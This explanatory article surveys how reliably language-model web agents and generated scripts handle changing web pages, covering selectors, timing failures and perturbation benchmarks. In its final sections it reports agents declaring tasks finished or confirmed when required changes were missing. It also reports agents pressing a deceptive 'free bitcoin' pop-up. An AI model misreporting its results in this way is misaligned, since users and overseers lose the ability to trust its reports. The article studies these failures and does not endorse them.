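# How reliably AI automates websites that change, and why demonstrations mislead about it

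## How language models operate websites, and what makes a page dynamic

Web automation is the use of software to do tasks on a website that a person would otherwise do by hand, such as filling in a form, collecting prices, or checking that a shop's checkout still works. Programmers have written such software for decades, usually for one site at a time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now take over much of that work, either by operating the website directly or by writing a program that does. In both cases the website may change, within a second of loading or over several years, and it is much easier to show the automation working once than to find out how often it works.

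### Web agents and generated scripts

A *web agent* is a language model that reads a web page, chooses an action such as a click, and repeats these steps until it marks the task as done. A *generated script* is a program that a language model writes once to operate or read a website, and that then runs without the model.

Suppose a user asks a web agent to book a table for two at seven on Friday evening. The agent opens the restaurant's booking page, sets the party size to two and looks at the page again. It picks Friday and looks again. If the page now offers 6:30 and 7:15 but not 7:00, the agent can choose 7:15 or ask the user. It then enters a name and phone number, submits the form and checks the next page for a confirmation. OpenAI offers developers a demonstration of a similar task, in which the model fills in a fictional reservation and asks for approval before submitting it. The software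 then checks the saved fields and the confirmation.

With a generated script, the model is given the booking page once, in advance, and writes the steps as code. Each step needs a *selector*, an expression that picks out one element of the page by its label, attributes or position. The code chooses "2" in the party-size menu, enters the date and presses the button for 7:00, usually by controlling a real browser through a library such as Playwright or Selenium. The following week, the same program runs with a new date, without the model. If the 7:00 button is gone and the code doesn't handle that case, the selector matches nothing and the program stops.

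Scripts are attractive because they cost less than agents. *Web Price Extraction* (2026) describes scrapers, programs that only read pages, which a model writes in a single call and which then run on thousands of pages. *Agentic Compilation* (Chundru, 2026) compares the costs for a job with five steps on each of 500 profiles. An agent calls the model 2,500 times. At 20,000 tokens a page (tokens are the word fragments in which companies bill for model use), this costs about $150, or $15 if the software reuses most of what the model has already read. Having the model write the workflow once cost less than ten cents. Chundru works for an automation vendor, and the $150 was calculated rather than billed, but the reasoning is sound because an agent's cost grows with the number of steps times the number of runs, while a script's model cost stays the same however often it runs.

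Models can also fail to write the workflow. In Chundru's tests, they produced a usable one in 46 of 50 attempts at copying business listings and in 8 of 10 attempts at filling in forms. An agent that completes a task also does not leave a script behind. In *Step-Aligned Script Generation with Verification and Recovery for Web Automation Testing*, Dhulipala (2026) distinguishes finishing a task in a live browser session from producing code that developers can inspect and replay from a clean start, with a check on the result.

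The two kinds now overlap somewhat. OpenAI recommends letting its model GPT-6 Astra write short pieces of code instead of returning individual clicks, so that one reply can hold several actions, a loop or a condition. This is still a web agent, because the model sees what each piece of code did before writing the next. Chundru's workflow runs without the model until a step fails, and only then calls it for a replacement selector. The practical difference is whether a model is there to react when the page differs from what was expected.

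### Observing, choosing, acting

A language model operates a browser through an application. In the setup that Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes for developers, the application sends the model a task, and the model replies with a request, such as reading the page or clicking a link. The application carries out the request in a browser and returns the result. This repeats until the model answers in ordinary text instead of requesting another action. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide to a similar system, compares the application to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

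*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each round into perception, action selection and execution, and the booking can go wrong at any stage. The model may misread which times are free. It may read them correctly but press "Join waiting list" instead of "Reserve". Or it may press the right button, but nothing happens because the site dropped the request.

Current models often return several actions at once, such as clicking the name field, typing the name and pressing Enter. The application runs them in order and stops at the first error. This saves time, but the later actions are based on how the page looked before the earlier ones ran.

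The loop normally ends when the model stops issuing actions, which doesn't prove that the restaurant has the booking. According to *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's documentation for controlling a whole desktop, Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking. Anthropic's sample code also limits the loop to ten rounds, and OpenAI's limits it to twenty.

### What the model gets to see

A person sees a rendered page. A model may get any of three versions of it, or a combination.

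The most complete representation of a page is its code, either the HTML that the site sends or the DOM (document object model), the browser's internal tree of everything on the page. But according to Chundru, the code for a single page usually takes 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the task.

The *accessibility tree* is a simplified text version of a page's structure that browsers produce for screen readers. Each line gives an element's role and label, such as a text box labelled "Search docs", and the application can attach a reference number that the model uses to click the element or type in it. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a form field for a weight takes more than 100 lines of HTML but only a few lines in the accessibility tree. Many sites do not fully follow accessibility guidelines, so their trees have gaps.

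A model can also work from screenshots, giving its clicks as pixel coordinates. It can then handle things the accessibility tree leaves out, such as a seating plan that the site draws as a picture. But small targets are harder to hit, and a screenshot shows only what is on the screen. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent using screenshots may have to scroll and look again before it can choose a button further down the page, while an agent reading the DOM or the accessibility tree may have that button in its input from the start.

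For changing pages, Anthropic advises developers to use references rather than coordinates wherever the tree is usable, because a reference still points to the right button after the layout moves. References also expire when the page navigates elsewhere or its DOM changes substantially, and the model then has to read the page again.

The best view depends on the model. In the experiments in *Read More, Think More* (2026), stronger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, did better with full HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. A score therefore reflects both the model and the view its developers gave it.

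### Four things "dynamic" can mean

A *static page* keeps the same content and structure during and between visits. A *dynamic page* changes during a visit, between visits or between users. This definition covers four kinds of change, and a page can be dynamic in one respect and static in the others. For example, a weather page may keep its layout for ten years while its numbers change every hour.

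A static page arrives complete, but many sites first send a nearly empty page with JavaScript, code that runs in the visitor's browser and fetches the rest. On the booking page, the form appears at once and the free times a second or two later. Bhardwaj, Diwan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond BeautifulSoup*, point out that the common Python tools BeautifulSoup and Scrapy read the HTML as delivered and by default do not run the page's JavaScript, so they would miss the free times. *Method for Aggregating Unstructured Data Using Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and recommends browser-driving tools such as Playwright for pages that load content with JavaScript. Those tools still have to wait for the content to load. Agents can ask for a pause, and Chundru's software waits until activity on the page and the network subsides.

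The layout may also shift, or something may cover part of the page. A banner may load above the form and push the "Reserve" button down, or a cookie notice may cover the button. The times, tables and button are the same, but they may have moved or become unreachable. On a static page, elements stay where they first appeared and nothing covers them.

Content can also vary by user, time or stock, even when the layout stays the same. A restaurant's 7:00 table may be free on Tuesday and gone by Wednesday. A regular customer who has logged in sees a saved phone number, while a new visitor sees an empty field. A static page would show every visitor the same thing on every visit, so a tester could write down the right answer in advance. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) notes that tasks on live websites do not always have a fixed right answer.

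Finally, owners redesign their sites over months and years. The restaurant replaces its drop-down menu with a calendar and puts the phone number on a second page. The page stays the same during any one visit, but a saved script depends on it matching an earlier version. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) isolates this kind of change using an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions modelled on different eras of web design. The tasks and data are the same in every version. The old versions look awkward, and some have the search box at the bottom of the page, but their underlying structure tends to be simpler. The modern ones add pop-up advertisements and suggestions that drop down as the user types, so a redesign can also introduce the other kinds of change.

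### Sandbox and live-site benchmarks

Researchers measure web automation with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The usual score is the *success rate*, the share of attempted tasks that end in the required result. Some benchmarks instead report a *checkpoint pass rate*, the share of a task's intermediate milestones that the agent reaches. The two rates are not interchangeable, because an agent that sets the party size and date but never submits the form passes some checkpoints and still fails the task.

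A *sandbox benchmark* runs its tasks on copies of websites that the researchers control. They can reset every copy to the same starting state, give two agents an identical test and repeat it a year later. But sandboxes are less realistic than live sites. Full replicas of modern sites are hard to build, as Xue and colleagues observe, so sandboxes contain few of them, and the copies do not change the way real sites do. A *live-site benchmark* runs on real public websites, so an agent tested in March and another tested in November may have faced different pages in what is nominally the same test.

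Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection published in 2023, and found that 47 percent were invalid or came with an outdated record of how to complete them. That figure gives some idea of how quickly tasks on live sites stop working, but it overstates the effect of redesigns because it also counts removed features and outdated tasks. Their own live-site benchmark leaves out sites with strong protection against bots, so it covers only the more accessible part of the web.

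These tests have alternated between the two approaches. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the first general platforms for web agents, which stored copies of web traffic so that tasks stayed reproducible "despite the transience of the web". A successor, MiniWoB++, used 125 minimalist interfaces, with tasks that *OpenHands* (2024) describes as easier and free of page changes. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected more than 2,000 tasks from 137 real websites, with recordings of people's actions, but an agent tested on saved pages could only follow the recorded path. WebArena, from the same year, set 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and other sites, and let agents choose their own route. WebVoyager moved to 15 live websites in 2024, and Online-Mind2Web (Xue and colleagues, 2025) used 136.

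### Doing a task once and doing it reliably

All of these scores are averages over tasks, and an average of single attempts doesn't show whether the same agent would get the same result if it tried a task again. *Capability* is whether a system can do a task at all, and *reliability* is how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts and under changed conditions.

Suppose an agent books the right table in 70 percent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who records three attempts has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one success to show (1 − 0.3³), but a customer who uses the agent once a week for three weeks has only a 34 percent chance of getting the right table every time (0.7³).

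Retries can hide this gap. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 models reached the same success rate at medium and high reasoning effort when allowed to retry tasks, although high effort may help them get a difficult task right the first time. Retrying a price lookup does little harm, but a failed first try at a booking may already have reserved a table on the wrong evening.

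Independence between attempts is also a poor assumption for scripts, because their failures come in streaks. A script can book the right table forty Fridays in a row and then, after the restaurant replaces its booking form, fail every Friday until somebody repairs the script.

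## Why changing pages should cause more failures

Automation can fail when a form is redesigned, when the page changes while a model is working out where to click, when the page loads more slowly than a script allows for, or when a click has no effect and no error appears. All of these problems are rarer on static pages, so dynamic pages should cause more failures.

### The delay between looking and clicking

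A web agent always acts on a slightly old view of the page, because the page keeps running while the model reasons. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts a single step of reasoning at 5 to 15 seconds. On the Forbes homepage, for example, an advertisement loads after the rest of the page and covers part of the area a reader would click to continue. An agent that looks before the advertisement appears and clicks afterwards may open the advertiser's page. A person would usually see the advertisement appear and avoid it.

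*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) calls an action *stale* if it was valid on the screen the model saw, but the screen changed before the click registered. This definition separates timing failures from bad decisions. An agent that picks the wrong evening for a booking, for example, has made a bad decision that it could also make on a static page.

Clicking by element reference instead of pixel coordinates prevents some of these misplaced clicks. If the button has disappeared, the click usually fails with an error, so the agent at least has a sign that something is wrong.

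But as Jiang and colleagues point out, references don't help when the button stays the same but the information around it changes. Suppose the restaurant adds a £20 deposit for the 7:00 table while the model is processing the page. The agent then presses the right button and accepts a deposit that wasn't on the page it read. Expiring login codes are also a problem. If the model takes longer than the code lasts, retrying with a new code is likely to fail in the same way.

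A rough calculation shows how the delay adds up. Suppose something important on a page changes at random moments, once every five minutes on average. An agent that takes 10 seconds per step has about a 3 percent chance of encountering a change on any one step, but a 49 percent chance over 20 steps. A person who takes one second per step has a 6 percent chance over the same 20 steps. Real changes are less evenly spread, and many come in the first seconds after a page loads, when an agent usually takes its first look.

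Browsers have no general command for freezing a page while a model generates its next action. Jiang and colleagues instead added a check for changes immediately before each click, which shortened the time in which a change could go unnoticed from around 10 seconds to about 0.13. The check also reacts to harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, so it can stop an agent unnecessarily on pages that update often. Another option is to watch the page continuously, but according to *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), this doesn't prevent actions based on outdated information if the new information can only affect the model's next decision.

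Scripts mostly avoid this problem, because they find an element and click it within a fraction of a second.

### Selectors that stop matching

The selectors in a generated script may not match the next version of the page. The most fragile kind is an absolute XPath, which gives the full path through the DOM to an element. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) gives an example from YouTube, where the "History" link moved from third to fifth place in a menu. A path that ends at the third item would then probably lead to a different link. Selectors based on an element's ID still work after this kind of move, but they break if a developer renames the ID.

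Software testers know this problem well, because an automated test of a website is also a script that clicks through it. In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) searched the history of 359 open-source projects for changes to selectors. In four projects that they managed to rebuild, they put the old selector back into a working test and ran it again. The test failed in 449 of 580 cases. In the other 131, the old selector still worked. These projects had unusually many selector changes, so the results are weak evidence of how often an average site breaks a script. They do confirm that outdated selectors make scripts fail, since the selector was the only difference between the passing test and the failing one.

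A selector can also match the wrong element after a page changes. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (Kluge and Stocco, 2025) compares Zoom's homepage in September 2022 and January 2023. A selector that matched a button for phoning the company in the first version matched the "Support" button in the second. A script using that selector would click the wrong button without an error and go wrong at some later step, where the cause is harder to find.

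Page changes don't explain every broken script, though. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) examined 120 scripts built from the Mind2Web recordings that no longer ran on the live sites. A script could have several causes of failure. Poor selectors contributed to 99 failures, and incidental page edits, such as a renamed ID, to 69. But 42 scripts contained data too specific to one time or situation, such as a fixed date, and these could have failed even if the site's design had stayed the same.

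### Waiting too little or too long

A script can also fail on a page that nobody has redesigned. Testers call a test *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others although the software is the same. Pei, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Flaky and Nearly-Optimal Time-based Treatment of Asynchronous Wait Web Tests*, collected 49 such tests from 26 web projects, running each candidate 100 times to confirm that its result varied. Thirty-six failed while looking for a page element, often before the element was ready. The other 13 paused for a set time that was too short. Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found that failing to wait properly was also the most common category of flaky test in Microsoft's projects.

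In 31 of the 49 cases, developers made the test wait longer. In 18 of those, the test had failed because an element wasn't ready, so a longer pause made failure less likely but still possible. Fixed waits also slow tests down, making them take up to 36 times as long in the experiments in *WEFix* (2024).

Software should wait until the page is ready, but it can't easily tell when that is. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* notes that a page may have a moving clock after it has finished loading, or stop changing for a moment while it is still loading.

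Zhang and colleagues describe a harder case on the travel site Agoda, where a script enters the ages of two children. After the script chooses the first child's age, that child's menu may stay in the DOM briefly. The script then waits for "7 years old" to appear for the second child, finds it in the first child's menu, and tries to click it just as that menu disappears.

Agents can also look too early. An agent that reads the booking page before the free times load may conclude that the restaurant is full. An agent working from screenshots may also have trouble with pages that differ only in appearance from one visit to the next. For *An Empirical Study of Web Visual Flakiness*, Pei, Sohn and Papadakis (2026) collected 262 cases of pages that displayed inconsistently. In 59.9 percent, elements were missing, late or out of place. The rest involved styling, such as fonts and colours, which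 would rarely matter to a script that reads only the DOM. They found these cases by searching developers' records for reported problems, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary visitors see them.

### Actions that fail without an error

Sometimes the element is present and the click reaches it, but nothing happens. *An Empirical Study of Web Flaky Tests* (Pei, Sohn and Papadakis, 2025) links some flaky tests to unstable interactions between the DOM and events such as clicks. For example, a button may appear before the page has attached the code that responds to it. In one case from the study of visual flakiness, choosing "Edit" from a menu should have placed the cursor in a text box, but sometimes didn't. A script that starts typing at that point would lose the text without any error message.

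Some failures leave visible evidence. *WAREX* (2025) describes half-loaded pages with a broken layout and dead buttons, which would prompt a person to refresh. An agent also gets a new view of the page after acting, so it has the information to notice that nothing changed, but it may not use that information. *BrowserForge* (2026) examined 100 runs of a small model and found that in 29 of them the agent clicked the same spot at least four times while the page stayed the same. Larger models probably do this less.

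Telling the model about the failure may not be enough either. The software in *WebFovea* (2026) compares the page before and after each action and tells the model if nothing changed. This feedback alone did not change the model's behaviour, so the developers added limits that the software enforces. The feedback also has to be accurate. An early version of the software missed changes inside embedded frames, and the model abandoned a click that had worked.

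Unnoticed failures are especially harmful at the end of a task, because the agent then reports a success that didn't happen. The worst overreporting in tests by Bai and colleagues was on pages where some buttons needed a double click. Agents there reported 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

Testers often repeat clicks that are ignored. In one example from *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026), developers of Firefox's iPhone app fixed a flaky test by replacing a single tap with a limited number of retries. The same fix on a "Reserve" button could book two tables if the first click worked and only the confirmation was slow.

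### How small error rates add up

These problems may affect only a few steps in a hundred, but web tasks have many steps. Tasks in Mind2Web average 7.3 actions, and a booking that includes logging in and paying can easily take 20. If every step has to succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes 82 percent of 20-step tasks. If a changed page lowers that per-step rate to 95 percent, the agent completes only 36 percent. To complete 90 percent of these tasks, it would need to get about 99.5 percent of its steps right.

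*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) also warns that small errors accumulate as a task gets longer, and argues for replacing individual clicks with higher-level actions. An agent that can set a departure date in one action has fewer chances to go wrong than one that has to open a calendar, find the month and click the day.

The formula underestimates how often an agent succeeds if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose the agent notices 80 percent of its failed steps and retries each of them once, again with a 95 percent chance of success. Its success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 98.8 percent, and it completes 79 percent of 20-step tasks.

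| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, no recovery | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 95%, no recovery | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 95%, with 80% of failures noticed and retried once | 94% | 79% | 55% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent notices 80 percent of its failures. If it notices only 12 percent, it completes 40 percent of 20-step tasks, barely more than it would with no recovery.

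Such a low figure is possible. *SilentProbe* (2026) studied agents that request data through APIs, interfaces for programs instead of people. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agent tried a different value in only 11, and none of those attempts recovered any data. In the recorded examples, the agents guessed synonyms such as "security" and "infosec" for a category whose actual name they had never seen. An empty search result on a website can be just as misleading. A click that does nothing gives an agent more evidence of failure, so web agents may notice more of their failures than these agents did.

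### Failures cluster by site

Steps are not independent in practice. If an agent can't operate a site's calendar, it will probably fail whenever it has to enter a date there. An early mistake can also make the final result wrong. If the agent selects the wrong Friday without noticing, the booking will be wrong even if every remaining step succeeds.

Sites also differ greatly in how much they change. Kluge and Stocco compared versions of 30 popular homepages at four-month intervals and checked whether any of three basic selectors still found each element. All three failed in 6 of 727 comparisons for the investment company Fidelity, but in 103 of 240 for Netflix.

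An agent's completion rate depends on whether its errors are spread evenly across sites or clustered on some of them. Suppose an agent gets 95 percent of steps right. If errors are equally likely on every site, it completes 36 percent of 20-step tasks. If it instead gets every step right on half of the sites and 90 percent of steps right on the other half, its average is still 95 percent per step, but it completes 56 percent of the tasks. That 56 percent is a poor guide to its performance on either group, because it completes every task on the easy sites and only 12 percent on the hard ones.

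Retries are also less useful when failures cluster. The calculation above gave the second attempt the same 95 percent chance as the first. This is reasonable if the site dropped one click by accident. If the button needs a double click, a second single click a few seconds later will fail too.

### Why an agent may cope anyway

But an agent doesn't have to repeat itself, because it looks at the page again and can change its plan. *Building Browser Agents* recommends giving the model a specific error message, such as "Element not clickable", and a fresh view of the page. Its sample instructions tell the model never to try the same action twice, but to look for a fundamentally different approach. If the restaurant replaces its drop-down menu with a calendar, a script looking for the menu stops, while an agent can use the calendar. On this view, dynamic pages need not hurt a capable agent much.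 People manage them well enough. The graduate students whom Bai and colleagues tested passed every checkpoint on the disturbed pages.

Zhang and colleagues found some evidence that models can adapt in this way. They took 98 scripts that had broken again after an earlier repair and gave OpenAI's model o3 the code, the error and a labelled screenshot of the current page. The model suggested up to five fixes for each script, and in 81 cases at least one got the script past the step where it had failed. These included 46 of the 50 failures caused by incidental page edits.

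It fixed none of the five failures caused by timing, pop-ups or third-party content such as advertisements. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and current models are much stronger than o3. But the difference makes sense, because a screenshot can show that a button has a new name or position, but not that the button needed another half-second before it would respond.

Redesigns should cause many more failures for scripts than for agents, because an agent reads the new page from scratch. Changes during a visit should still cause trouble for agents, especially if they are slow or don't check whether their last click did anything.

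## Experiments that disturb a page during a task

Reasoning about late clicks and unresponsive buttons suggests that changing pages cause failures. To measure how many, researchers give an agent the same task on a normal page and on a version with a *perturbation*, a disturbance they add on purpose, such as a pop-up or a button that sometimes doesn't respond to clicks. The instruction and the required result are the same in both, so if the agent does worse on the disturbed version over many tasks, the perturbation is the likely cause.

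### Six disturbances compared

Bai and colleagues published their StressWeb benchmark in April 2026. They wrote 149 tasks, then used an AI agent to build ten websites that support them, including a shop, a restaurant reservation service, a calendar and an email system. People checked the sites and corrected small faults.

Eight models attempted every task in seven conditions, one clean and six disturbed. A model had up to 100 steps per task, and at each step it received the page's HTML, the current and two previous screenshots, and a record of its own actions. Scripts compared the page with the task's checkpoints after every action, so the scores are checkpoint pass rates, not success rates.

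In the "noisy DOM" condition, the researchers split up text and added hidden decoy elements to the page's code. In "distorted layout", they resized, rotated and moved what the visitor sees. In "failed actions", each click or text entry had a 35 percent chance of having no effect. In the last two conditions, some buttons needed a double click. One condition explained this in writing, while in the other a single click only selected the item.

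| Condition | Average checkpoint pass rate | Lowest and highest model | Steps per task, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54.3% | 43.0–61.4% | 7.0 |
| Noisy DOM | 49.8% | 40.9–57.9% | 7.0 |
| Distorted layout | 45.8% | 38.3–54.8% | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | 46.1% | 39.7–54.0% | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 38.0–50.3% | 9.7 |
| Double click, with notice | 31.3% | 20.8–39.4% | 7.8 |
| Double click, without notice | 26.2% | 20.5–33.7% | 7.7 |

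The clean average is the figure Bai and colleagues report, although their eight individual scores average 53.9 percent. People passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions.

Every perturbation lowered every model's score, but most of the agents' failures on these sites would have happened anyway. On the clean sites, agents missed about 46 percent of checkpoints and averaged between 49 and 80 steps on tasks that took people seven. With pop-ups they missed 57 percent, so roughly four-fifths of those misses would have happened without the pop-ups. The share was about three-fifths even on pages that required a double-click without notice.

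The setup may explain part of the weak clean performance. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model from 2025, had the highest clean score, ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which would be surprising if the test measured only model capability.

Rearranging the page hurt the agents' performance much less than changing how it responded. Distorted layouts lowered the average by 8.5 points, while double-click buttons lowered it by 23 points with a notice and 28 without one. One likely reason is that the agents also had the page's HTML, where a moved or tilted button keeps the same label.

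### Trying again and trying something else

The agents handled ignored clicks better than it appears from the table. One of these tasks takes a person about seven actions. If the site ignores 35 percent of actions and the agent never repeats any, all seven will work only 5 percent of the time (0.65⁷). Counting partial progress, the agent would complete about a quarter of the steps. The tested agents kept about 85 percent of their clean score, so they must have repeated most of the actions that failed.

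People also repeated each failed action until it worked. They took 10.3 steps to complete a seven-step task, close to the roughly 10.8 expected if each action works 65% of the time (7 ÷ 0.65).

Repeating a single click is useless on a double-click button, so the agent has to give up its assumption about how the button works, and most agents didn't. In 96 percent of runs on the double-click pages without notice, the agent issued the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58 percent on the clean sites. The longest streak was 92 identical actions. Average run lengths ranged from 82 to 98 steps, so many runs must have reached or come close to the 100-step limit.

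A written notice helped some models more than others. When the page explained the double click, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 28.9 to 39.0 percent, but GLM-4.6V, an open model from China, rose only from 20.5 to 20.8 percent. Both remained well below their scores on undisturbed pages. People needed less than one extra step in either version.

### Faults on the way to the browser

*WAREX*, first published in 2025, adds faults to existing benchmarks. It uses a proxy, a program that relays messages between the agent's browser and the website. The proxy can delay the website's response or replace it with an error page. This works with both live sites and copies, and requires no changes to the website or the agent.

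The experiments covered three faults. For a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then displayed an error page. For a server error, it returned code 500, the standard code for a problem on the site's side. The third fault delayed the page's JavaScript by ten seconds, which left pages half loaded. A person should be able to overcome the first two easily by refreshing the page.

The main agents all used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. They attempted 660 tasks from WebArena, 112 from REAL, which uses replicas of popular sites, and 643 from WebVoyager, which uses live websites. The success rates are for whole tasks.

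| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 9.0% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| WebVoyager | 42% | 2% | 41% | 30% | 41% |

On WebArena, the agent took an average of 12.6 steps without faults but only 3.2 after a network error, and in many runs it gave up and reported that the task was impossible. The cost per task fell by 71 percent, which a company that watches only its spending could mistake for an improvement.

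WebVoyager's agent lost much less to server errors, because its developers had programmed it to go to Google when a page failed and it could then find another way to the information. All three agents used GPT-4o, so the difference came from the software around the model.

JavaScript that loaded late had mixed effects. On WebVoyager, success rose by about 2 percent, probably by chance. Delays of more than five seconds clearly reduced the success of the agents on WebArena and REAL, which controlled the browser through Playwright. WebVoyager's agent, which used the older library Selenium, got worse only when delays exceeded 30 seconds. How much a slow page affects an agent therefore depends greatly on how the browser software waits.

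These agents had little trouble with ordinary pop-ups that had a close button, but deceptive ones misled them almost every time. When a pop-up promised free bitcoin for pressing "Accept", the GPT-4o agent pressed the button in 109 of 112 tasks.

### Teaching agents to refresh

The table also contains the results of a simple remedy. The researchers added a few sentences to the agent's instructions, telling it to refresh the page after a temporary error. On WebVoyager, this restored almost all of the lost performance. On WebArena it recovered a little under half of the loss from network errors and about half of the loss from server errors. (The text of *WAREX* gives a gain of only 0.25 percent for server errors on WebVoyager, which doesn't fit its own table.)

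The instruction did not help with network errors on REAL. The success rate fell from 4.5 to 3.6 percent, but that is a drop from five tasks to four, which is too small to be evidence of harm. The agent no longer gave up early. It took 19 steps per task, three times as many as without the instruction, and still failed almost every task, so getting an agent to recover evidently requires more than keeping it going.

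Models may also fail to connect the instruction with what they see. With the same instruction, an agent based on the open model Qwen2.5-VL refreshed 90 times in the server-error tests on REAL but only twice in the network-error tests. A person would probably refresh in both cases.

Training is another option. The 2026 journal version of *WAREX* trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on recorded runs in which an agent met a fault and recovered. The trained model's rate of recovering from errors was 88.9 percent higher, in relative terms, than the untrained model's. That could mean a rise from 9 to 17 percent of errors or from 45 to 85 percent, so the result supports training as a method but doesn't show how reliable the trained model is.

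### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of StressWeb or *WAREX* on the leading models of late 2026. The closest are two experiments from September 2026, which mostly tested models released earlier that year.

For *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues built copies of seven kinds of website, including an email service, a travel site and a patient portal. They paired each of 519 tasks with a disturbed version. Some disturbances were technical, such as slow responses or temporary server errors. Others changed the content, for example by adding near-identical products next to the one the user wanted. A run passed only if, at the end, the site's database contained every required change and nothing protected had changed.

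| Model | Clean | Disturbed | Share of disturbed runs declared finished that had failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% | 85% |

The average drop was 22.9 points. Most results come from a single run in each condition, so chance affects individual tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 41.7 percent of the tasks it had solved on the clean sites, but it also solved a few disturbed tasks that it had failed on the clean sites. The overall drop is more dependable because such gains and losses largely cancel out. In three repeated runs on 140 of the tasks, the two Claude models each lost about 27 points on average.

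On the same 140-task subset, people passed 76.4 percent of clean tasks and 66.4 percent of disturbed ones on their first attempt. When they immediately repeated a task, the gap shrank to 5.7 points. Yin and colleagues compare the agents with these second attempts and conclude that agents' pass rates fall three to five times as much as people's. First attempts are a fairer comparison because the agents had no rehearsal, and by that measure the agents' pass rates fell about two to three times as much.

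*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, four using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, on altered copies of websites. Each agent attempted each task three times, and a task counted as passed if any attempt succeeded. By this generous measure, the agents scored 13.8 to 42.9 percent lower than on the unaltered websites.

The best performer's score, the share of tasks completed in at least one of three runs, fell from 85.6 to 71.4 percent. A user who gets only one attempt would see a lower success rate, which could be as low as 34 percent if the three runs of a task are independent.

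The software around the model made a large difference. Another GPT-5.5 agent, using WebVoyager's software, passed only 31.3 percent of the clean tasks and 17.9 percent of the disturbed ones. A demonstration described as "GPT-5.5 using a browser" could show either agent.

Wu and colleagues found, as StressWeb did, that changes in appearance reduced scores the least, by 16.0 percent, compared with 23.1 percent for changes in how the interface responds and 26.7 percent for misleading or ambiguous content. When the appearance changed, agents that clicked by screen position lost relatively little, while several that selected elements from the page's structure lost more. These data do not support the idea that access to the page's code protects an agent from visual changes, but Wu and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the agents differed in so many other ways.

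The two experiments found different effects from timing problems. Delays and interruptions were the most damaging category for Wu and colleagues, at 35.3 percent. In the tests by Yin and colleagues, disturbances that called mainly for patience lowered pass rates by an average of 10 points, compared with 33 for those that required the agent to check its work. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because Wu and colleagues also tested phone apps, where they counted an incoming call or a notification as a timing problem, and these reduced successes to zero. They also allowed only ten steps per run, so each step spent waiting used up a tenth of the limit, while Yin and colleagues allowed forty. The patience results come from only about 25 tasks per model.

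A model's score on undisturbed tasks is a poor guide to how far its score will fall when the tasks are disturbed. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten newer models that work through software tools instead of web pages. Hunyuan 3 and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on one set of undisturbed tasks, but Qwen3.8-Max's score fell almost three times as far when the researchers added disturbances.

### Successes that didn't happen

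Agents in the StressWeb tests overstated their success even on clean sites. The factor of 5.3 mentioned earlier, from the double-click pages, doesn't necessarily mean that agents claimed more successes there, because the ratio of claimed to actual successes can rise sharply when actual successes become rare. For example, an agent that claims 60 successes on clean sites and achieves 50 has a ratio of 1.2. If it claims 53 on disturbed sites and achieves only 10, the ratio rises to 5.3, although the agent claims fewer successes.

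The last column of the table from Yin and colleagues is easier to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro declared nearly all of its disturbed runs finished, but the task had failed in 54 percent of those runs. If it also declared nearly all of its runs on the clean sites finished, about 28 percent of those declarations would have been wrong. The two Claude models declared only about 65 percent of their disturbed runs finished, but those declarations were no more accurate than Gemini's.

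An agent can declare a run finished without claiming success, for instance by admitting that something is missing. Yin and colleagues searched the agents' final reasoning for words such as "saved" or "confirmed" and found them in 1,454 of the 3,037 failed runs they classified. In each of those 1,454 runs, a required change was missing. Searching for single words will misclassify some of them, but many clearly contained mistaken reports of success.

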